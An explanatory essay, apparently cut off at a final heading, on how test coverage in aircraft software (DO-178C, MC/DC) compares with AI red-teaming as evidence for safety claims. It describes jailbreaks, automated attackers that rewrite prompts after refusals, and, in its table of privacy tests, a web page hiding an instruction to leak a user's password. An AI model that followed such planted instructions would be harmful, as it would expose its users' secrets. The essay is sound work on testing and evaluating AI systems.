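# Test coverage and AI red-teaming: what safety claims the testing can support

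## Coverage criteria, red-teaming and safety claims

Test coverage measures how much of a system a set of tests has exercised. AI red-teaming means trying to make a model or an AI system behave harmfully in order to find its weaknesses. Software makers cite test coverage, and AI developers cite red-teaming, to support safety claims. A safety claim is a statement that a named system is acceptably safe in some respect, under stated conditions.

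Software test coverage and AI red-teaming developed separately. Developers of safety-critical software follow written rules about what their tests must exercise. For civil aircraft, these rules are in DO-178C, the guidance aviation authorities use to approve such software. People who red-team general-purpose AI models, which take almost any request in ordinary language, have no agreed rules of this kind. *AI Red Teaming*, published in November 2024 by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, treats red-teaming as one part of the testing, evaluation, verification and validation that engineers have applied to software for more than four decades, and urges evaluators to build on the lessons of that work.

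### Tests, requirements and coverage

For example, the payment machine at a car park exit runs a program that calculates the charge when a driver inserts a ticket. The operator has written four requirements, which state what the program must do. The first 30 minutes are free. A longer stay costs €2 for every started hour since arrival. Nobody pays more than €12 a day. A lost ticket costs €12.

A test is an input together with a check on the output. For example, the tester enters a stay of 90 minutes and expects the machine to charge €4. The grader is the person, program or model that decides whether the response counts as a failure. For this machine, the grader can be a line of code that compares two numbers.

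A coverage criterion (textbooks also call it a test adequacy criterion) is a rule stating which items, called coverage items, a set of tests must exercise before the testing counts as sufficient. If the items are the operator's requirements, four tests satisfy the rule: 20 minutes, 90 minutes, ten hours and a lost ticket. Engineers call this requirements-based testing, because every test derives from a written requirement and traces back to it.

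The items could also be lines of code. The tester runs the same four tests while a tool records which lines the computer executes, and the share executed is the structural coverage. Suppose it is 90 percent, and the unexecuted lines handle tickets whose arrival time is later than the departure time. That happens one night a year, when the clocks go back, and no requirement mentions it. The tester can then raise the missing requirement with the operator. Stricter structural criteria include the MC/DC criterion for aircraft software, which applies to each condition inside a decision.

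Testers use a coverage criterion to decide when to stop on grounds other than a deadline or an empty budget. Readers who weren't involved in the testing use it to see what was left out. For example, a report might state that the tests covered four of four requirements and 90 percent of lines, and then list the lines that never ran. A team that runs out of time at 70 percent, before meeting the criterion, can still provide an exact list of what it did not reach.

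A program can meet a coverage criterion and still contain a fault. If the programmer wrote "less than 30" where the operator meant "30 or less", a driver who stays exactly half an hour pays €2 for a stay that should be free. All four tests still pass, even though every requirement has a test and the faulty line has run.

### What a red-team exercise consists of

The term "red-teaming" comes from military war games, in which a "red team" played the enemy. Cybersecurity then adopted it for tests in which hired attackers try to break into a particular network. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, described the AI version after a workshop in December 2024. Testers are told what the model is not supposed to do, then prompt it repeatedly with different strategies until it does it. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent.

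Beyond that core meaning, people use the term loosely. Participants at the workshop acknowledged that red-teaming had no established best practices, and the term often just means finding out what a model can do. Interviews in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) suggest that the meaning still varies with practitioners' backgrounds: those from reinforcement learning saw red-teaming as a problem of exploration, while those from language processing saw it through familiar classification tasks. The two groups would therefore judge thoroughness differently, the first by whether any areas remain untested and the second by the error rate on a fixed set.

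Most exercises still have the same parts. The organisers first set a scope, usually with a threat model, which describes the system, the weaknesses of interest and the circumstances in which they might matter. A later CSET post on red-teaming tools compares this to testing a bank. A bank worried about burglars gives its red team lockpicks and rope, while one worried about a smooth talker gives it personnel files. The team with the lockpicks will learn very little about whether a stranger could talk a clerk into opening the vault.

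The testers then make their attempts, each of which may be a single message, a long conversation or an automated run in which one model rewrites its attack after each refusal. Grading is much harder than at the car park, because nobody has written down the right answer to an open-ended request. Another AI model often does the grading. CSET found that over half of the 18 tools it examined that run tests directly against a target model used AI graders, with no discussion in the documentation of how reliable the grades were. None of the tools explicitly provided for human grading.

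Red-teaming produces logs of the exchanges, a set of findings and often an attack success rate, the share of attempts in a given test set that produced the harmful behaviour. Developers then fix what they can and publish some account of the testing, commonly in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model.

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues examined six public red-teaming exercises, including those for GPT-4 and Bing Chat and an event at the hacker conference DEF CON, and surveyed 104 research papers. They found three types of team: handpicked experts, crowds recruited online or at events, and language models. Crowd testers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, whereas two of the exercises ran for six or seven months. Testers with little time kept returning to kinds of harm that were easy to produce, so harder ones may have gone untested. Only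 three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and there was no standard for reporting what the developers had fixed. None of the exercises led to a decision to withhold the model, but all six exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

Reporting was still inconsistent two years later. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 38 manual exercises and 190 automated methods. Human testers worked for between thirty minutes and two weeks. Automated attackers stopped when they succeeded, when further attempts brought no improvement, or after a fixed number of queries (20 in one widely used method). These stopping rules are not coverage criteria, because a time limit or query count doesn't show what the testers tried. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) claims that exercises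 end as soon as harmful content appears. That fits many automated attack loops but is too sweeping for campaigns that lasted half a year.

Disclosure of scope is just as uneven. Some of the works in the 2026 review print their instructions in full, some withhold them to prevent misuse, and some mention red-teaming without describing the instructions. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) made a preliminary check of nine public disclosures about leading models and found only one result that gave exact numbers for both failures and trials.

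The missing instructions matter because instructions affect the result. Feffer and colleagues held the attacking model and the attack method fixed and varied only the instructions, using five real templates, three domains of harm and three levels of detail. They used each of the 45 resulting versions for 100 attacks on each of five models. In their statistical model, changing the domain of harm shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as changing the model under attack (about 1.31). The attackers and the grader were all AI models, so it is unknown how large the effect is among human testers. The conclusion that an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed" hardly depends on the size of the effect.

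### Why finding nothing is weaker than finding something

The underlying difficulty is older than AI. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1969) considered a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit numbers, which has 2<sup>54</sup> possible inputs. At some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years, so a tester who treats the circuit as a closed box can only sample, and may miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". Even a million correct products would not prove that the circuit always multiplies correctly, though a single wrong one would disprove it. He proposed reasoning from the mechanism's structure instead of treating it as a closed box.

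*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that the remark is too strong if taken literally. A passed test shows the absence of a bug for that one input, and when there are few enough possible inputs, a tester can try them all. The car-park program takes an arrival minute and a departure minute within a day, which gives about two million pairs, and a computer can test every one.

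Neither exception helps much with a language model. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10<sup>80</sup> messages of just twenty words. Models also commonly pick their words partly at random, so the same message can get a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on the next. Kaur cites a case from the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2 in which one attack disrupted the model in only about half of the sampled responses, so a tester who tried it once might well have recorded a pass.

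CSET likewise says that red-teaming a language model can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that there are none. The results are "a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions". But people tend to hear "we will red-team this model for safety" as a promise that the model will be safe afterwards.

A clean result still provides some evidence, and how much depends on how rare the failure is. If a model fails on one request in a hundred, the chance that it passes 520 independent test prompts is about 0.5 percent, by Kaur's figures. If it fails on one in a thousand, the chance is 59 percent. A clean result is therefore good evidence against a common failure but almost no evidence against a rare one. This is a problem because the harms that worry people most are often rare.

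A red-team finding is only as reliable as the grader's judgement, and it concerns the version tested, which the developer may have changed since. Harmful text from a model also does not establish that anyone could use it to do harm. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* notes that red-team reports rarely compare what people achieve with the model to what they could achieve with an ordinary web search.

### Five kinds of statement

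Anyone who plans a red-team exercise, or judges a claim based on one, needs to know which of five statements the exercise supports. The statements require different evidence, and an exercise can support one without supporting the others. For example, testers may make a model fail in the first minute but cover almost nothing, or they may work through a long list of items and find failures in half of them. Each statement also needs an operating domain, which is the stated conditions of use under which it is supposed to hold.

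1. A weakness exists. One failure is enough, provided that the grader judged it correctly and that others can reproduce it.

2. The tests exercised these listed items. This takes a list and a record that ties each test to an entry on it. The statement concerns the testing, and says nothing about safety until someone adds how the tests came out and why the list is the right one.

3. A stated effort found nothing. Its worth depends on who the testers were, what access and time they had, and what they were looking for. "Our red team found no serious problems" leaves all of that out, so a reader cannot tell a month of expert work from an afternoon.

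4. The failure rate is below a bound. No failures in 520 independent trials put the rate below 0.57 percent, or about one in 174, with 95 percent confidence. That holds for requests like the ones in the test. Extending it to real use requires knowing the operational profile, which is how often each kind of input occurs there, and a determined attacker will not keep to the profile.

5. The failure cannot occur. Sampling never earns this one. It takes a trial of every possible input, a proof from the structure of the system, or a barrier outside the model: an assistant with no connection to a mail server cannot send the company's accounts to a stranger, whatever anyone persuades it to write.

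## How aircraft software testing supports a claim

A joint American and European committee completed DO-178C in November 2011. It updates the 1992 version, DO-178B, without rewriting it. Most published studies are about the older version, but the coverage levels are the same in both.

Developers work in a fixed order. They work out what the software could do to the aircraft, write requirements, derive tests from the requirements, and check that every requirement has a test. They then measure how much of the code the tests ran.

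### From hazards to a software level

Safety engineers start with the aircraft functions that software will perform, such as flight control or fuel management, and ask what would happen if each one stopped, went wrong or acted when it wasn't supposed to. Rushby (2011) notes in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that a function that misbehaves is often more dangerous than one that stops. A safeguard against one hazard can also create another. For example, an automatic system for putting out fires in the cargo hold can itself fail, so the engineers have to analyse it too.

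The software level depends on the worst consequence a failure could have. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, which usually means losing the aircraft. Level E is for software whose failure would not affect safety. Developers must show they have met 71 objectives at Level A, 69 at B, 62 at C, 26 at D and none at E. For 30 of the Level A objectives, someone other than the person who did the work must check it.

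The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies complete aircraft or engines, not flight software by itself, because, as Rushby explains, many hazards come from unexpected interactions between systems that looked separate. A claim about flight software therefore concerns a particular function in a particular aircraft, so the software's operating domain is fixed from the start.

### Requirements and the tests that come from them

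Software engineers turn the system requirements assigned to software into high-level requirements, which state what the program must do. They then write low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to code from. Design work also produces "derived" requirements, which do not come from the system documents. Safety engineers must assess these separately because the original hazard analysis could not have covered them. Developers record links, called traces, between requirements, code and tests, so a reviewer can start from a requirement and find its code and tests, or start from a line of code and find the requirement that explains it.

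Testers take both the input and the expected result from the requirement. Some tests use ordinary inputs, while robustness tests use abnormal ones, such as a reading outside the range a working sensor can produce, because the software has to handle those too.

A reviewer then checks that every requirement has tests of both sorts. *Testing Strategies for Model-Based Development* (Heimdahl, Whalen and colleagues, 2006) reported that engineers used their judgement to decide whether a requirement had enough tests, because no objective measure existed of how well tests cover requirements written in ordinary prose. So even in aviation, the claim that software was tested enough rests partly on expert opinion. But those experts have a finite list of requirements to check tests against, which nobody has for a general-purpose AI model.

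As in the car park example, tests for every requirement can still leave code untested. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), a NASA guide for people who write or check aircraft software, gives the example of a requirement to monitor a stop light. One programmer might write a program that checks whether the red lamp is lit. Another might write one that reports red whenever the green and yellow lamps are both off. The two programs agree as long as one lamp is lit, but if the power fails, the second still reports red. A tester who has only the requirement doesn't know which program is being tested, and may never test it with all the lamps off.

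### Measuring what the tests ran

Structural coverage addresses this gap. A tool adds small probes to the code to record what runs during the requirements-based tests. (Researchers have since tried counting neurons in AI models in much the same way.) Because the probes alter the program, the team usually also runs the same tests on the unaltered version and compares the results.

The criteria get stricter as the level rises, and they refer to conditions and decisions. A condition is a single true-or-false expression, such as "altitude is above 2,500". A decision is the whole expression formed by joining conditions with "and", "or" and "not".

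| Level | Worst result of a failure | What the tests must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | MC/DC: as for Level B, and each condition changes its decision's outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous | Decision coverage: every decision comes out both true and false, and every entry and exit point runs |
| C | Major | Statement coverage: every statement runs |
| D | Minor | No structural coverage |

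Ground spoilers are panels that rise from an aircraft's wings after touchdown so that its weight settles on the wheels. A program might be required to raise them when the pilot has armed them (A) and either the landing gear is carrying weight (B) or the wheels are spinning (C). The decision in the program is then "A and (B or C)".

One test with all three conditions true makes the program raise the spoilers, which is enough for statement coverage. A second test with all three false makes the decision false and completes decision coverage. If the programmer typed "or" where the requirement has "and", the faulty program would raise the spoilers in mid-air as soon as the pilot armed them, but it would still pass both tests.

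### MC/DC for one decision

For each condition, MC/DC requires a pair of tests that differ only in that condition and have different outcomes. Four tests are enough for the spoilers. Each test's name gives the values of A, B and C in order.

| Test | Armed (A) | Weight on gear (B) | Wheels spinning (C) | Spoilers rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | True | True | False | Yes |
| FTF | False | True | False | No |
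| TFF | True | False | False | No |
| TFT | True | False | True | Yes |

The pairs are:

- For A, TTF and FTF. The gear carries weight in both, and the spoilers rise only when the pilot has armed them.
- For B, TTF and TFF. The pilot has armed the spoilers in both and the wheels are still, so only the weight on the gear can explain the difference.
- For C, TFT and TFF. The gear carries no weight in either, and the spoilers rise only when the wheels spin.

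Three separate pairs would take six tests, but TTF and TFF each belong to two pairs, so four are enough. These four tests expose the mistyped "or", because in TFF the faulty program raises spoilers that should stay down. They also expose a program that leaves out any one of the three conditions.

Trying every combination would take eight tests. A decision with n independent inputs has 2<sup>n</sup> combinations, whereas MC/DC usually needs a minimum of about n + 1 tests. Hayhurst and colleagues report some 20,000 logical expressions in the software of five Level A units from 1995 airliners. Of these, 16,491 had a single condition and two had 36 or more. With 36 inputs, trying every combination at 100 tests a second would take almost 22 years, while MC/DC needs about 37 tests. For the single-condition expressions, about four-fifths of the total, MC/DC requires nothing beyond decision coverage.

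Some decisions don't allow such pairs. In "(A and B) or (A and C)", changing one A also changes the other. For these decisions, the NASA guide's method is to trace the logic of each test and check whether the condition affected the outcome or another condition masked its effect.

Tests that achieve full MC/DC can also miss a fault. Suppose the programmer used an "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of B and C is true. This program passes all four spoiler tests, which still achieve full MC/DC. On an ordinary landing, however, the gear carries weight and the wheels spin, so the exclusive or is false and the spoilers stay down. A tester working from the requirement would almost certainly have included an ordinary landing, but one trying to satisfy the criterion with the least effort would have had no reason to.

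MC/DC can also miss errors in numerical limits, such as the half-hour limit at the car park. Suppose a program must switch an output on above an altitude of 2,500 but actually does so above 9,000. Tests at 25 and 32,000 satisfy MC/DC without revealing the error. Hayhurst and colleagues recommend testing at 2,499, 2,500 and 2,501, which is one more test than MC/DC requires and checks the requirement far better.

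### What an uncovered item triggers

Suppose the coverage tool shows that no test has demonstrated the effect of condition C. Under DO-178C, any additional test has to come from a requirement. Developers get no credit for reading the code, finding an input that exercises C and adding it to the tests. DO-248, a companion document that answers common questions about the guidance, explains that someone who writes tests from the code cannot notice a requirement that the programmers forgot to implement, and will tend to accept whatever the program outputs as the right answer.

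The team therefore has to find out why the existing tests missed the item. There are four usual explanations:

- A test is missing. The requirement covers the behaviour but the testers did not try it fully, so they add a test.
- A requirement is missing or inadequate. The code does something that the requirements fail to mention, like the car-park program's handling of the night when the clocks go back. The team corrects the requirements and then writes tests for them.
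- The code is dead, meaning that it serves no requirement and nothing should be able to reach it. The team removes it, because experience has shown that "unreachable" code sometimes runs after all.
- The code is deactivated. It is there on purpose but should not run in this aircraft, perhaps because it belongs to an option that another airline ordered. The team has to justify its presence and deal with the risk that it runs anyway.

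A gap in coverage can also reveal a programming error. In one example from Hayhurst and colleagues, the requirement is "A and (B exclusive-or C)", but the programmer has typed B in place of A. Four requirements-based tests all pass. They would give full MC/DC on a correct program, but on this one they leave a case uncovered. The engineer finds the wrong letter when going back to the requirement to write the missing test.

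DO-248 gives structural coverage three purposes. It provides evidence that the team verified the code to the degree required for its software level, it supports the case that the software has no unintended functions, and it establishes how thorough the requirements-based tests were. If the tests show that every intended function works, and coverage shows that they exercised all the code, the software is much less likely to contain an unintended function.

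Rushby points out that a less obvious benefit is more detailed requirements. The tests come from the requirements but must reach every branch of the code, so the requirements need nearly as much branching detail as the code. A tool that generated tests directly from the code could report the same coverage percentage without anyone having written detailed requirements.

MC/DC measures the coverage of tests that the team has already derived from requirements. If those tests reach the required coverage, the team doesn't have to write more. For this reason, specialists object to the phrase "MC/DC testing". Holloway, in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*, remarks that people who use it are speaking very loosely, or don't know what they are talking about, or both.

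### The accident record

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, observe that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure of verification, the step in which developers show that the software meets its specification and safety requirements. They find this notable because the methods are quite elementary, consisting mainly of code reviews, automated code analysis and testing, with very little mathematical proof. They trace the failures that did occur to wrong or missing requirements, and sometimes further back to the hazard analysis or the organisations involved.

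Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. A function called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. A single faulty sensor could trigger it, and the engineers had not addressed how likely or dangerous such a fault would be. In both crashes the sensor data were wrong and the software pushed the nose down as designed. A test derived from the same requirements would have passed this behaviour, and no amount of structural coverage would have changed that result.

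Before those crashes, Rushby and Holloway both wrote that nobody had attributed a fatal airliner crash to a software error. That is still true only if software that correctly carries out a bad requirement doesn't count as being in error. The narrower statement about verification has held up, and it is the relevant one for judging coverage.

Rushby still lists one accident with serious injuries and several incidents that involved software, and calls some of the flaws egregious enough to make one wonder how they passed DO-178B. Essentially all of the flaws came from improper requirements, and none came from programming errors. But outsiders can rely only on the incident reports, because the companies do not publish their internal data.

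It is also hard to say how much of the good record is due to coverage. Manufacturers put aircraft software through massive amounts of system testing, for which they claim no certification credit under DO-178B. Nobody has flown a comparable fleet with software that wasn't tested for MC/DC. The record is therefore good evidence for the whole process of developing and certifying aircraft, but only indirect evidence for any single criterion in it.

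### Whether coverage predicts fault detection

Researchers can isolate the effect of coverage more easily in ordinary software. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) studied five large open-source Java programs, the biggest with 724,000 lines of code, in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*. They drew 31,000 suites (sets of tests) at random from the developers' tests, in fixed sizes of 3, 10, 30, 100 and so on. A tool made thousands of copies of each program, each with one small deliberate fault, such as a reversed comparison. A suite's score was the share of these "mutants" that it detected. They also measured each suite's statement coverage, decision coverage and coverage under a demanding criterion similar to MC/DC.

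They compared coverage with fault detection using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when both measures rank the test suites in the same order and about 0 when the two rankings are unrelated. With suites of all sizes together, tau was between 0.79 and 0.95, partly because a larger suite tends to run more code and catch more faults. Among suites of equal size, the correlation was always lower, typically low or moderate. For the date library Joda Time, it fell from at least 0.80 to almost zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on the suite size and the coverage criterion.

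Inozemtseva and Holmes learned hardly anything from the stricter criteria that they hadn't learned from statement coverage. They concluded that coverage helps to find under-tested code but is a poor target, and that aviation's MC/DC rule may add expense without necessarily improving quality.

Others read the evidence differently. In *Should We Use Mutation Score Instead of Coverage for Measuring Test Suite* (2015), a researcher who works on mutation testing was concerned about how people were discussing the study online. The researcher took the study's main result to be the strong relation between raw coverage and mutants detected, since the weak relation appeared only among suites of the same size. *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), from the same conference, starts from the fact that developers seldom compare suites; they have one and want to know how good it is.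 Across a large set of real projects, statement coverage was the best predictor of how many mutants a suite would detect, ahead of branch and path coverage.

The dispute continued for years, and Holmes returned to it as a co-author of Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), which proposed a way to estimate how likely a test set that fully meets a criterion is to detect a given fault. This estimate is closer to what someone judging a finished test campaign needs to know than a correlation across thousands of partial suites.

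The Java results carry over to aircraft only in part. The random suites rarely reached very high coverage, whereas at Level A the tests must cover everything or the team must explain any gaps. Some earlier studies had found that coverage began to matter only when it was very high. Inozemtseva and Holmes endorse using coverage to find under-tested code, which is also its purpose in DO-178C. Their results still undermine the common inferences that a suite with 85 percent coverage is better than an equally large one with 80 percent, and that a stricter-sounding criterion must be more informative.

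Research on automatic test generation bears more directly on aviation. Tools can now generate test inputs until a coverage criterion is satisfied. *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*, by Gay, Staats and colleagues, examines how well the resulting tests find faults. In some experiments, suites generated for coverage caught fewer faults than random tests of the same length.

Slides in the Software Engineering Center's *Assessing Testing Evidence Do We Know How* (2015) show a likely reason. The tool that generates the tests looks for a short, simple input that reaches the item. In the slides' example, the generated test has two steps, with every value but one false or zero. The random test beside it has four steps and values such as −1,513 and 16,394. The generated test reaches its item but affects very little else. A condition may also change its decision without affecting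 any output that the tester checks.

Programmers can also make the criterion easier to meet. In *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on the Effectiveness of MC/DC*, Gay, Rajan and colleagues studied four real avionics systems and warned that restructuring a program can "cheat" MC/DC. For example, if a programmer splits the spoiler decision into two lines, "X is B or C" and "raise the spoilers if A and X", three tests, TTF, FFT and TFF, give MC/DC for each line. But a program that ignored the wheels would pass all three, because in the only test where the wheels spin, the pilot has not armed the spoilers. The one-line version requires a test such as TFT, which catches the fault.

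*A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, by Hayhurst and Veerhusen, cites a 1999 survey in which more than 75 percent of respondents in aviation software called the MC/DC requirement difficult, and 74 percent called its cost substantial or nearly prohibitive. Many also doubted that it found errors. But the paper also cites a case study by Dupuy and Leveson, who first tested software on its functions alone and then added tests to reach MC/DC. The added tests found important errors in code that the functional tests had not covered, and reaching MC/DC did not cost much more than meeting weaker criteria.

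That is one case study, but it follows the order in DO-178C, where testers run functional tests first and then measure coverage to find what those tests missed. The poor results come mostly from experiments that aimed for coverage from the start. Overall, the evidence favours using coverage to find gaps in a set of tests and gives little support to writing tests to achieve coverage.

### Why the method seems to work

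DO-178B gave little or no reason for its individual objectives. Holloway set out to reconstruct its implicit assurance case, which is the structured argument, with evidence, that software meeting the objectives is fit to fly. An assurance case about safety is called a safety case.

Much of the argument depends on the assumption that the safety engineers have put everything needed for safety into the requirements before the software developers start. If they have, software that meets its requirements is safe enough, and the developers need to show only that the program is correct. Holloway notes that correctness does not imply safety in general. It does here only because of the safety engineers' work, and MCAS is an example of what can happen when that work is inadequate.

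The reasons given for the particular coverage criteria are thin, especially for Levels B and C. A later edition of DO-248 includes a rationale, in which the committee "deemed" statement coverage satisfactory for Level C and considered decision coverage sufficient for the greater hazard at Level B. For Level A, the committee wanted developers to explore all the logic but accepted that trying every combination was impractical, so it settled on MC/DC as a compromise. It drew on three aircraft programmes that had borrowed a method for testing hardware circuits. The choice therefore came from engineering experience, and the rationale that Holloway quotes contains no estimate of how many faults each criterion would catch.

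Rushby thinks the method works partly because its prescriptions are sound and partly because of the industry around it. Investigators study every accident and incident, and later standards include the lessons. Passenger aircraft are similar, and major changes come 10 or 20 years apart, so one set of rules can fit them all. A few experienced companies do most of the work, aircraft manufacturers watch their suppliers closely, and engineers with FAA approval review each project throughout. Rushby worried in 2011 that outsourcing was already weakening some of these conditions. Developers in other fields do not get these conditions by adopting a coverage criterion.

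Regulators set tolerable failure rates for aircraft functions, but the objectives in DO-178B are all about correctness, and software at a higher level has to meet more of them. This leaves open why meeting more correctness objectives should lower the failure rate. Rushby suggests that the additional evidence raises the probability that the software contains no safety fault at all, which would make failures less likely. That explanation is reasonable, but the coverage figure does not measure that probability.

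### What full MC/DC entitles a developer to say

Suppose that the makers of the spoiler software report 100 percent MC/DC at Level A, with every test passed. If they followed the procedure, they can make this statement:

> This version of the software passed the tests we derived from every one of its written requirements, including tests with abnormal inputs. Those tests executed every statement, made every decision come out both true and false, and showed that each condition could change its decision's outcome by itself.

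The engineers can also say that unintended functions are less likely because the tests exercised all the code. If the tests missed any code, the engineers must list it and explain why. Another engineer can check each part of the statement against the traces and the coverage records.

The testers cannot claim from these results that the software is free of faults, since the faulty exclusive-or version of the spoiler program also reaches full MC/DC. They also cannot give a failure rate, because they chose the tests to exercise requirements and code, not to sample real flights. The hazard analysis and its validation are the basis for judging whether the requirements are the right ones.

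If the tests were written from the code instead of the requirements, 100 percent MC/DC supports only the much weaker claim that every condition affected the outcome of its decision. It doesn't show whether those effects were the ones the aircraft needed.

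## Deciding what has to be covered

Coverage is the share of items on a list that have been tested, so it depends on what the list includes. If red-teamers try 60 of the 80 harmful tasks they have listed, they have covered 75 percent. If a colleague then adds 80 more tasks to the list, coverage falls to 37.5 percent, although neither the model nor the tests have changed.

Aircraft engineers have a list of what to test before testing starts, because it comes from the requirements. Anyone planning a red-team exercise for a general-purpose model has to write that list first, and some safety engineers doubt that this is possible for a model considered in isolation.

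### The safety engineers' objection

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object to red-teaming as evidence that AI models are safe enough for military use. They use "safety" as engineers do, to mean that a system does not affect its surroundings in a hazardous way. That depends on where and how people use the system, so they reject testing for "general" safety. They point to type certification, in which an aviation authority approves one design against stated airworthiness requirements. No standard test covers all vehicles, and they see no more reason to expect one that covers all AI models.

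Khlaaf and West also think that AI developers took the term "red-teaming" from cybersecurity, where it means testing whether an organisation can detect and respond to an attack, and changed its meaning. They suggest that the developers probably wanted boundary testing or stress testing, in which engineers try edge cases and fringe inputs to discover unknown ways a system can fail. They argue that AI red-teamers do not establish the context against which to measure a hazard, so red-teaming results cannot show that a system meets a safety requirement.

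For example, suppose a model gets the dose of a sedative slightly wrong. This is a serious hazard in an app that tells parents how much to give a child, but only a nuisance in a pharmacology quiz, so a tester who has only the model cannot judge how serious the error is.

Testers also lack a limit on how often an AI system may fail, so they can't tell whether an attack success rate of 2 percent is acceptable. Khlaaf and West describe the safety integrity levels that engineers use to state how often a safety function may fail when needed, from at most once in ten demands at Level 1 to at most once in 10,000 at Level 4. They want elected representatives and regulators to decide what risk is tolerable, and complain that AI companies instead promise to avoid "catastrophe" without defining the word or giving a number.

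This is a strong objection to safety claims based on red-teaming, but not to using red-teaming to find weaknesses, which doesn't require a list. Boundary testing also requires a defined boundary. A tester at the car park can try 29, 30 and 31 minutes because the operator's requirement contains the number 30, but a rule against helping with weapons contains no such number, so somebody has to decide where the boundary lies. A red team still has work to do once the requirements exist, because boundary tests don't normally include an opponent who rewrites the input after each refusal, as real attackers do.

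Bloomfield and Rushby divide traditional safety engineering into eight steps. In the first five, engineers describe the environment, state what the system must do in it, look for hazards, write safety requirements, and check that these deal with every hazard. In the last three, they specify the system, build and verify it, and assemble the assurance case. The maker of a foundation model, a general-purpose model that other companies build into their products, does not know what those products will be, so the first five steps fall to the product developers. The later steps are difficult because nobody understands in detail how the model works. Engineers have to rely on random testing, red-teaming and similar methods, which Bloomfield and Rushby say "deliver very low confidence".

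When the environment is unknown, one approach is to assume the worst. Bloomfield and Rushby see this approach in the commitments made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, which focus on extreme misuse. They object that nobody explained how the cases were chosen, and that studies of healthcare, law and education identify very different hazards. They would prefer to take a set of representative applications through all eight steps.

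Nuclear engineers choose worst cases more systematically. They define "design basis events", such as the largest credible tsunami, and justify each one as a limit on what the plant must withstand. A sea wall that holds against the largest wave will also hold against smaller ones, so one event covers the whole range. Bloomfield and Rushby think it may be hard to draw up an adequate set for AI, where events vary in many ways at once. Requests to a chatbot also can't be ranked by size as waves can. A model may refuse a very dangerous request but grant a milder one that is worded more cleverly.

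A planner can still write requirements for the model itself, restrict its use until someone can list the conditions, or put the model inside a system that conventional software can check and make the safety claim about that system.

### Writing requirements for the model

Some developers publish behaviour specifications, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, which state how a model should behave. Developers also publish usage policies, which tell customers what they may not do with the model. A threat model describes who might attack and how. Together these documents contain many rules, but most need further work before anyone can test them.

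Take the rule "The assistant does not reveal a user's confidential data to third parties". Suppose that the assistant works for an employee called Anna. It can read her email, calendar and files, reply to messages, send calendar invitations and open web pages. The tester goes through the rule and lists what each part could mean:

- The confidential data could be Anna's home address, her salary, a medical appointment, a password or an unannounced business deal.
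- The third party could be a colleague without access, a client, a user at another company or the operator of a website.
- The data could leave in an email, a calendar invitation or a web request.
- The assistant could quote the data, paraphrase it, confirm somebody's guess or supply enough clues to work it out.

Multiplying 5 by 4 by 3 by 4 gives 240 coverage items. The tester strikes out any that cannot occur and records the reason. Each remaining item needs a test and a condition for passing it, such as these:

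| Item | Test | The assistant passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Salary, colleague, email, quoted | A colleague asks for Anna's pay "for the budget sheet" | The reply does not give her pay |
| Medical appointment, client, email, guess confirmed | A client writes that Anna must be at the clinic on Thursday and proposes Friday | The reply gives no more away than it would if Anna had a sales meeting on Thursday |
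| Password, website operator, web request, quoted | A web page contains a hidden instruction to put Anna's password in the next address the assistant opens | No web request contains the password |

The team can now report, for instance, that it tested 212 of 240 items, and name the 28 it did not test. Several things are still hard to put on the list of items.

Facts that are harmless individually can reveal a secret when combined. If Anna's mailbox contains 30 such facts, there are 435 pairs of them and more than a billion possible combinations. Any of these might give away the business deal, and nobody can write a test for each.

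Whether information is confidential also depends on who is asking and why. Telling a client that Anna is away on Thursday is normally harmless, but a burglar could use the same information. Anna may also want the clinic to have her address. An assistant that disclosed nothing would pass all 240 tests, so the list also needs cases where Anna has authorised a disclosure and the assistant should make it. A refusal can also leak information, since "I can't discuss Anna's medical appointment" confirms that she has one.

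Coverage also depends on how requests are worded. Stays of 95 and 100 minutes take the same path through the car-park program, so testing one is a reasonable substitute for testing the other. Testers have no comparable reason to expect a model to treat two phrasings of a request alike. A tester can mark an item as covered after a single polite question, even though a more persistent colleague would have made the model fail.

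Open-ended red-teaming can help fill gaps in the list. If a tester discovers that the assistant pastes confidential files into an online translation service, and no item describes this, the team has found a missing requirement as well as a leak. It can then add the item and test it properly. Aircraft engineers do much the same when they find that code their tests never executed serves a purpose nobody wrote down.

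The main advantage of written requirements is that outsiders can read the list and argue about what is missing. But the developer usually writes the list and can leave out whatever the model does badly, which is the main drawback. A requirement can also be wrong, as the one for MCAS was. The example partly supports Bloomfield and Rushby, because the rule alone would not have produced these 240 items. The tester also had to know something about the product rather than the model, namely that this assistant reads email and opens web pages.

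### Measuring how well tests match a prompt

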